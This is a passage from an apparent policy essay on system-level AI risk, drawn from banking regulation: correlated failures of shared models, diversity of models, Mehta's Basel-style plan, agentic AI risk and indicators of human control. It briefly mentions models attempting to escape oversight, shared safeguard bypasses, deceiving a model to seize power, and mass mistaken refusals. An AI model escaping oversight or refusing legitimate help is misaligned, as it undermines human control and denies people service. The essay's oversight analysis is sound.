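If the developer gets that number wrong, every copy makes the same mistake. Suppose the training needs 400 hospitals, not 200. Helping three in four leaves only about 250, so the training ends. The country saves £75 million but loses £200 million, leaving it £125 million worse off, which is worse than if the copies had helped everyone. Helping half the hospitals would have been safer. It saves only about £50 million, but the training survives whether it needs 200 hospitals or 400. If 200 is enough, this margin for error costs the country about £25 million in savings, just as holding capital costs a bank something in good times.

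Anthropic warns that Claude's errors can be "duplicated across conversations" and become harder to correct. It gives this as one reason Claude should usually raise concerns or decline instead of taking drastic action alone. The advice makes sense when a copy of Claude suspects a crime and might be wrong. But refusals can be duplicated too, and a mistaken one repeated a thousand times can deny many people useful help.

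A developer can test a change on a small share of requests before applying it to all. This catches errors that show up quickly, such as bad medical advice. It would probably not reveal that hospitals will stop training doctors, because that might take years and would happen only after many hospitals had changed. By then, a better model could not bring the doctors back. If all hospitals follow the same rule, there are also no others to compare them with to see what went wrong. Supervisors who looked for unusual banks before 2008 had a similar problem when all banks made the same kind of loans.

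### Several models or one well-tested rule

Using several models could limit the damage from a shared mistake, but only if they are good enough and different enough. Suppose either one model serves every hospital or five models each serve a fifth of them. Each model may have a flaw that makes it give bad advice about handing over work, and the country suffers serious harm if most of the models are flawed. In the last two rows of the table, the five models are linked in 56% of cases, so that all are flawed or all are sound, and independent in the rest. This gives a correlation of 0.56, the figure Hossain and colleagues found for three leading models' errors on general questions.

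| Models in use | Chance that at least one is flawed | Chance that most are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| One, with a 5% chance of a flaw | 5% | 5% |
| Five, 5% each, independent | 23% | 0.1% |
| Five, 5% each, correlation 0.56 | 13% | 2.9% |
| Five, 20% each, correlation 0.56 | 41% | 14% |

Replacing the single model with five equally good, independent ones makes serious harm very unlikely but small failures more common. The opposite happened to Wagner's two banks, which failed less often after they diversified, but always together. With a correlation of 0.56, five models still help, but much less. If developers test the five less carefully, so that each is four times as likely to be flawed, the single well-tested model is much safer. The correlation comes from individual answers, so it is only a rough guide to whether whole models would share a flaw.

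Experiments with panels of AI judges also give mixed results. In Kohli's main test, nine judges voting together were right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Hossain and colleagues found that three leading models were right 93.3% of the time on general questions, compared with 91.5% for a panel that also included weaker and more varied models. But on safety questions, the varied panel did better, scoring 71.3% against 68.0%.

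A panel that votes also differs from five models that each serve different hospitals. One bad judge on a panel can cause a wrong decision where the best judge alone would have been right. The purpose of using different models in different hospitals is to prevent one model's error from affecting them all, and variety can do this even if it doesn't raise the average quality of advice.

Using a variety of models could sacrifice little accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research which found that, for many tasks, many equally accurate models give conflicting predictions about individual people. But requiring hospitals to buy from several companies might not be enough to ensure variety. Ross and colleagues found no significant link between models sharing a developer and trading alike, and in one of Kim and colleagues' datasets, two models from different companies gave the same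 wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong. Someone would have to test whether the models err in different cases.

Variety may also matter when someone tries to seize power illegitimately. Anthropic points out that this used to require many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse, and it wants Claude to act as one of these "many hands". If copies of one model replace them all, the copies will probably all refuse or all obey. A well-trained model could be a stronger barrier than a divided army, but anyone who found one way to deceive it, or gained control of its training, could get every copy to obey.

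Whether to use one model or several depends partly on how quickly people would notice a mistake and whether they could undo it. If a model gives bad tax advice, people will soon complain, and correcting one model is quicker than correcting five. But if the mistake slowly destroys skills or institutions that people need to run things themselves, a correction may come too late. That is a good reason to use several different models for such decisions, and to have some organizations still do the work without AI.

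## Proposals for system-level oversight of AI, tested against the banking record

A rule that lets three in four hospitals hand over their X-rays to AI works only if somebody knows roughly how many hospitals are needed to train doctors and how many have already switched. In finance, governments gave this kind of job to new public bodies after 2008. For AI, the job could be done by each developer, a body that developers run together, or a public regulator.

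### Who could watch the total

Suppose 1,000 councils can each save £50,000 by letting AI decide residents' appeals, and 750 have done so. One developer finds 300 of them in its records, a second finds 250 and a third finds 150. The other 50 run downloaded models on their own computers, where no developer can see how they are used.

If human review has survived so far, the next handover has a 1 in 250 chance of ending it, which gives an expected cost of £400,000. The largest developer, counting only its own customers, would estimate the chance at 1 in 700 and the expected cost at about £143,000. If the three developers pooled their figures, they would estimate the chance at 1 in 300, which is much closer to 1 in 250.

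| Who watches | What it can see | What it can compel | Why it might hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | Requests to its own models | Changes to its own models | Refusals cost it customers |
| A body that developers share | Its members' combined figures | Only what members agree to | Members compete and can leave |
| A public regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand, from users as well as developers | Whatever the law allows | Voters and companies like growth |

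A developer can act fastest because it can change a model for all its users at once, but it also earns money whenever AI takes over a person's work. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations asked the US Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards, and to make independent audits mandatory, because voluntary transparency extends only as far as companies allow (ARI, 2026). They were mainly worried about accidents with advanced models, but their argument applies even more to the loss of human roles. Developers have a reason to prevent further accidents after an embarrassing one, but they have less reason to limit the replacement of human reviewers because they sell that service.

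The New York clearinghouse, a shared body of American banks, pooled its members' cash reserves in the panic of 1873 but not in later panics, because the members found it hard to act for their common benefit. AI developers also compete, and agreeing to turn away a certain kind of customer might break competition law. They could more easily agree to count requests and give the totals to a government.

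A regulator could ask the councils how many appeals people still hear, instead of relying on the developers' records. This would also cover the 50 councils with downloaded models. But counting is not enough if the regulator cannot act on the figures, as Britain's Financial Policy Committee could not with pension funds.

### A plan modeled on Basel III

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) sets out a detailed plan for a regulator. Mehta argues that existing AI safety rules resemble microprudential regulation because each concerns a single model or a single decision to release one. The plan covers AI that laboratories use internally for research, testing and production. These models are often more capable than publicly available ones and are subject to few rules.

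The first half of the plan is a reporting system. Laboratories' own testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous abilities, attempts by a model to escape oversight, security breaches and hidden flaws in a model's goals. A government coordinator would rank the reports by severity and pass them to standing groups of experts. Each group would have agreed on its response in advance, such as cutting a model off from the network.

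The coordinator could also notice patterns that no single laboratory can see, such as the same trick getting past the safeguards of two laboratories, or several laboratories crossing a danger threshold in the same few months.

The second half of the plan sets safety requirements according to risk. The main measure is a model's exposure:

exposure = compute × autonomy × reach

Compute is the effective amount of computing used to train the model. Autonomy runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system seen so far. Reach reflects how many people and other systems the model could affect, and also runs from 0 to 1, relative to the most widely deployed model.

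A model with compute of 100 units, autonomy of 0.5 and reach of 0.2 has an exposure of 10. If the laboratory connects it to more systems and its reach rises to 0.6, its exposure triples to 30 without any retraining. A completely isolated model would otherwise score zero, so Mehta sets a small minimum reach for very capable models.

A second measure counts hours of safety testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access to the model. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 500 hours by fully independent testers count as 500 if the testers can examine the model's inner workings, but as 100 if they can only send it questions. A third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions.

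If a model has high exposure, little testing or a low consistency score, the laboratory would have to isolate it more strictly, give it fewer tools, deploy it more slowly and have independent auditors check it more often. These controls take the place of a bank's capital.

The controls would also tighten when the whole industry speeds up. Mehta proposes an index based on growth in the combined exposure of the most important laboratories and on their models' results in tests of dangerous abilities and agentic work. The coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but could use its own judgment, as authorities do with the credit-to-GDP gap.

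Mehta matches six parts of the banking rules with counterparts for AI. The table's last column adds how each part has worked in banking.

| In banking | In Mehta's plan | Experience in banking |
|---|---|---|
| Capital based on risk | More testing, isolation and audits for riskier models | Before Lehman failed, official ratios hardly distinguished strong banks from weak ones |
| Extra capital for the most important banks | Stricter rules for the most important laboratories | Banks' scores do not rise if all large banks grow together |
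| Countercyclical buffer | Controls that tighten when capabilities surge | The American buffer was still at zero when the pandemic struck |
| Public disclosure | Published figures on computing, safety tests and incidents | Disclosure can inform markets but may make banks more alike |
| "Living wills" for winding up a failed bank | Plans for shutting down or retiring a dangerous model | In 2023 the authorities still guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank |
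| Experts at central banks | A government unit that can check laboratories' claims | British regulators exposed large differences between banks' models, but only in 2009 |

The exposure formula has the same weakness as the scores for large banks. It measures autonomy and reach relative to the leading system, so the results stay the same if every laboratory doubles the reach of its models. Mehta sees this as an advantage because the scale moves with the industry, but anyone monitoring total exposure needs to know when autonomy or reach grows across all systems at once.

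Relaxing the controls when progress slows also makes more sense for laboratories than for society, because organizations could keep replacing people with models for years after the models stop improving.

Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking fails in several places. Auditors can check a bank's capital in its accounts, but no such accounts exist for what a laboratory's models can do. Investors constantly reassess a bank's risk, but no market price reflects a laboratory's. AI capabilities can change within weeks or months, which gives supervisors less time than a credit boom does. If a dangerous model spreads, there is no equivalent of a central bank acting as lender of last resort by supplying cash in a financial crisis.

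The lack of a market price may matter little, since bank share prices showed hardly any sign of trouble before April 2007. Having no lender of last resort is a much bigger problem because the controls would have to work the first time.

Mehta also considers the objection that the plan could create false assurance because its measures are estimates built on other estimates. Mehta replies that the measures are a first attempt and would be tested and corrected using simulated emergencies. This is reasonable for a pilot, but regulators also relied on estimated capital ratios for years before the crisis showed how uninformative they were.

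The plan would give a regulator much better information about laboratories. It would do less about incentives, because the laboratories would supply many of the figures that determine their own restrictions. Mehta suggests that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, could receive the reports, and that the government's AI testing center could evaluate them. Neither can currently require reports or enforce the plan's controls, so the plan would start as a voluntary pilot.

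Mehta designed the plan for AI inside laboratories, not for the slow loss of human roles. A later version could cover released products, but its measure of reach would still show only how many people use a model, not whether they could manage without it.

### Why more AI agents do not dilute a shared fault

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, show why mistakes by thousands of AI agents don't average out when the agents share a model. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

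In their example, each agent's own mistakes cause harm of 0.15 on average. The shared model also has a 3% chance of a fault that would add 1 to the harm from every agent. The expected harm per agent is therefore 0.15 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.18.

Nagaraj and Lee measure the danger by expected shortfall, which here is the average harm in the worst 5% of cases. With many agents, the harm from separate mistakes averages out to about 0.15. The shared fault adds 1 when it occurs, and it occurs in three of every five of the worst cases, so the expected shortfall is 0.15 + 3/5 × 1 = 0.75. In a simulation with 2,048 agents, it was 0.752. Without the shared fault, expected shortfall would fall toward 0.15 as the number of agents grew.

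In general, if the fault has probability *p* and adds harm *M*, the average over the worst share *q* of cases is

average harm from separate mistakes + *M* × *p* ÷ *q*

as long as *p* is no larger than *q*. The number of agents does not appear in the formula.

The table extends the example to several models. It assumes that each model runs an equal share of the agents and that the models' faults are independent.

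| Number of models | Expected harm | Average harm in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Using more models does not reduce the expected harm, but it makes the worst cases much milder. In practice, the benefit would be smaller, because leading models often make the same mistakes.

Agents can also fail together without sharing a model, if they copy one another. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents that pass on 10% of the average harm from other agents in normal times but 60% under stress. If the average harm without copying is 0.15, stress raises the average harm with copying from about 0.17 (0.15 ÷ 0.9) to about 0.38 (0.15 ÷ 0.4). If stress has a 3% chance, the average harm in the worst 5% of cases is 0.29, compared with an expected harm of 0.17. The researchers assume that copying increases under stress and suggest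 testing this by experiment. If they are right, someone would also have to limit which agents can influence one another.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that governments should limit shared dependence on any single model before problems occur, because monitoring cannot remove the shared risk. Their case is strongest for irreversible harm, such as an irrevocable payment or a deleted database, because a monitor detects it only after it has happened.

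Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, distinguish sudden disasters, such as a blackout caused by an AI-run power grid, from slow erosion, such as growing polarization through social media. A gradual loss of human roles is closer to slow erosion. If councils take ten years to hand over their appeals to AI, a regulator that counts the handovers could still act in the fifth year. Monitoring is therefore more useful for protecting human control than Nagaraj and Lee's conclusion suggests, provided someone acts before people lose the skills to do the work.

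A regulator could apply a limit on dependence using only the models' market shares. But the leading developer would oppose it, and so might hospitals that want the best model. A government would probably need new powers to impose the limit, because competition authorities can act against a company that abuses a dominant position, but a popular model with a hidden fault involves no abuse. The government would also have to make sure that smaller developers tested their models just as carefully.

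### What current and proposed laws cover

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that it classifies as having "systemic risk" to evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has the advanced capabilities that put it in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk is too narrow. It covers only risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affect the EU market, and can spread widely through products built on those models. On the reading they think prevails, it excludes any risk that older models pose to roughly the same degree, however serious that risk is.

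This would probably exclude the councils' problem, because an older, cheaper model might decide appeals well enough to threaten human review too. A model can also stop being among the most advanced when a better one appears, even if just as many people still depend on it.

A code of practice from July 2025, which helps developers comply with the Act, lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or shut down a model. This would not cover a country that could no longer run its courts without AI but whose people could still direct and shut down every model. Developers who follow the code must also consider other risks to society, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that this will have much effect.

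Hacker and colleagues propose judging systemic risk by how large the harm is, whether it exceeds the sum of harms to individuals, whether people can reverse it, and whether it can spread unpredictably. Gradual disempowerment would easily qualify. A broad definition makes it harder for companies to know their duties, but they sensibly suggest that the law could recognize systemic risk in any model and still impose the heaviest duties only on large developers.

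Even a broader definition would leave each developer assessing its own models. If 750 councils use three developers' models, each developer could truthfully report that its own model had not ended human review.

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three serious proposals on the most advanced AI, none of which was law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, somewhat like Mehta's controls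 for a surge.

The power to block a model is far stronger than anything the BIS had before 2008, and evaluators inside a company would not have to rely on the company's account of its models. But this power applies to one model at a time, so a model could pass every evaluation and still replace the last people who know how to hear an appeal.

In December 2025 the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board published *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025). The report warns that if many banks use the same model, a flaw or a bad data update could make them all fail at once. It adds that standard stress tests, which track what banks owe one another, do not capture this risk well.

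The advisers also consider that people may come to rely on AI so completely that they can no longer do the work themselves. This could have lasting consequences even if the AI behaved ethically. The danger is almost the same as gradual disempowerment, though the advisers treat it as a possible future and focus on its effects on finance.

They think that existing tools, such as capital requirements and automatic halts in trading, will probably keep the financial system resilient if regulators adjust them. But they also write that the dominance of a few AI providers and the use of similar models may require fundamental changes to the rules. Their confidence in existing tools therefore seems more convincing for absorbing losses than for preventing a shared fault, because more capital could help banks survive a bad model but would not make them use different models.

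The advisers recognize that financial authorities have no power over AI developers, most of which are outside the EU. They suggest making developers bear some of the losses their products cause, which would improve incentives if courts could tell who was responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign when human roles disappear gradually. If human review ends after 750 handovers, a court could not easily decide which developer should pay.

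They also want supervisors to have their own experts and, ideally, their own AI systems. Supervisors who depend on commercial AI tools might come to rely on what the industry tells them. Supervisors were at a similar disadvantage before 2008, when they knew less than banks did about complex derivatives.

### What to measure

A regulator with the right powers would still need something to measure. There is no official measure of collective human control, and a single number would probably leave out too much. The table lists some candidate measures. Nagaraj and Lee propose the first two as signs of risk in groups of AI agents, and the rest follow from the ways people could lose control.

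| Indicator | How to measure it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on a few models | Sum of the squared market shares in one field of work | Different models with the same fault |
| Time between human checks | Number of steps AI takes before a person reviews its work | Reviewers who approve everything |
| Quality of human checks | Share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch | Kinds of error nobody thought to plant |
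| Supply of skills | Number of qualified people and trainees | Skills that fade without practice |
| Ability to work without AI | Unannounced drills with the AI switched off | Backup staff that several institutions share |
| Economic influence | Labor's share of national income and of tax revenue | Causes other than AI, and loss of political influence |

The first indicator is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 for three models with 50%, 30% and 20% of the market. It is 1 for a single model and 0.2 for five models with equal shares.

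Planted errors are useful because people can formally approve decisions without checking them well. If reviewers caught 90 of 100 planted errors last year and catch 30 this year, people are losing control of the decisions, even if someone still signs every one.

Drills are the most direct test of the ability to manage without AI, but a regulator that ran them one institution at a time would repeat the mistake supervisors made with banks. Suppose each of 100 hospitals needs ten extra doctors when its AI is off, and an agency has 50 doctors available at short notice. Every hospital would pass its own drill by calling the agency. If a fault in a shared model affected all the hospitals on the same day, the agency could supply only five of them. Some drills therefore have to involve many institutions at once, like the Bank of England's exercise with about 50 financial firms.

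Nagaraj and Lee suggest that a regulator could check whether broad indicators leave out something important by using them to predict risk and comparing the prediction with a detailed assessment of the system. In their simulation, the indicators explained 95% of the variation in risk when they covered everything that mattered, but only 53% when one important cause was hidden. A regulator could also predict hospitals' drill results from their number of qualified staff. If hospitals with plenty of qualified staff did badly, the staff figures would be leaving something out, such as a lack of practice.

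None of these indicators shows what level is too low. Economists could compare credit growth with past banking crises, but the credit-to-GDP gap was still sometimes a poor guide, and there is no record of societies that lost control to AI. A regulator could instead set cautious minimums for each essential service, such as being able to handle urgent cases for two weeks without AI, and explain publicly what it would do if a service fell below them.

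### Could the overseer become the problem?

Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gradually bends its regulator to its own interests. Mehta describes how companies do this by lobbying, hiring former officials and influencing the wording of rules. AI companies are already involved in writing the rules. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticized a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim considered the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even create legal obstacles to stopping the release of a dangerous model.

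This is one journalist's assessment, and a company may lobby without capturing anyone. But a regulator whose powers the industry helped to design could be weak from the start. Mehta suggests making officials wait before they take jobs at laboratories, disclosing private meetings, and hiring enough experts to check what companies say. High compliance costs could drive out small developers and leave more people relying on a few models, so Mehta would put the heaviest requirements on the largest laboratories.

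According to Mehta, a government could also misuse an overseer to spy on laboratories under the pretext of safety, force them to build secret access into their models, or punish companies that fell out of political favor. Monitoring human control would add further dangers. A list of courts and ministries that cannot work without AI would help anyone who wanted to take them over, and an official who could decide which newspapers and campaign groups may use AI would have great power over public debate.

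Mehta proposes restricting by law what officials can do with the data, collecting as little of it as possible, allowing appeals to courts, and having the overseer's powers expire unless the legislature renews them. Mehta concedes that these limits would reduce the risk but not remove it. A regulator would be less dangerous but slower to act if it only collected totals and left decisions about each service to the officials already responsible for it.

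Organizations will also try to look safer than they are. Banks lowered their risk-weighted assets by choosing convenient assumptions for their own models. Later Basel rules therefore required banks to count at least 72.5% of the figure produced by a standard method. If the standard method gives 100 and a bank's own model gives 50, the bank must count 72.5. Mehta proposes a similar comparison for AI, with standard tables for autonomy and reach, publication of both results, and audits.

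A council could game a rule on human review just as easily, by having one clerk approve a thousand AI decisions a day. A regulator could expose this by planting errors, but the council might then train the clerk to spot only planted errors. The regulator would have to keep changing its tests, which would make its older figures less comparable with the new ones.

### Building resilience instead

Some researchers would put more effort into helping society cope with whatever AI does. In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on how quickly models improve. They call for institutional reform and consider resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks.

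For the councils, resilience would mean preserving the ability to hear appeals without AI. Suppose the government could keep the training courses open and enough reviewers in practice for £10 million. All 1,000 councils could then use AI and save £50 million in total, leaving the public £40 million better off. Nobody would need to know how many councils could otherwise hand appeals over to AI before human review was lost, which developers' models the councils used, or whether the next model would be much more capable.

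This is similar to Malz's case for more bank capital, which protects a bank against many kinds of shock without anyone having to predict them. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI risk has no equivalent of capital. Money can cover any financial loss, but safeguards against one kind of AI harm often do nothing about another, and no reserve can undo an irreversible act. They are right about a deleted database or a leaked secret. But when the danger is a slow loss of skills, people who can still do the work are a fairly close equivalent. Like capital, they cost money in good times and help when AI fails, whatever the cause, because they can take over the work.

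Skills can't be moved between fields the way money can. A doctor who reads X-rays cannot hear a housing appeal, so each essential service needs its own reserve of skilled people. Skills also fade if people don't use them, so the government might have to permanently set aside one in 20 real appeals for human reviewers, even when AI would decide them faster.

Resilience also fits some parts of society better than others. A government can pay for spare reviewers, but a company that keeps spare staff may lose business to one that doesn't. If people lose political influence because the state no longer depends on their work or taxes, a reserve of trained reviewers will not restore that influence.

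Someone would still need the authority to fund the reserve, since each council would prefer that the others pay. A national government could charge each council £10,000 when the council hands over its appeals. Each council would still save £40,000, and the charges would cover the £10 million if all 1,000 councils switched.
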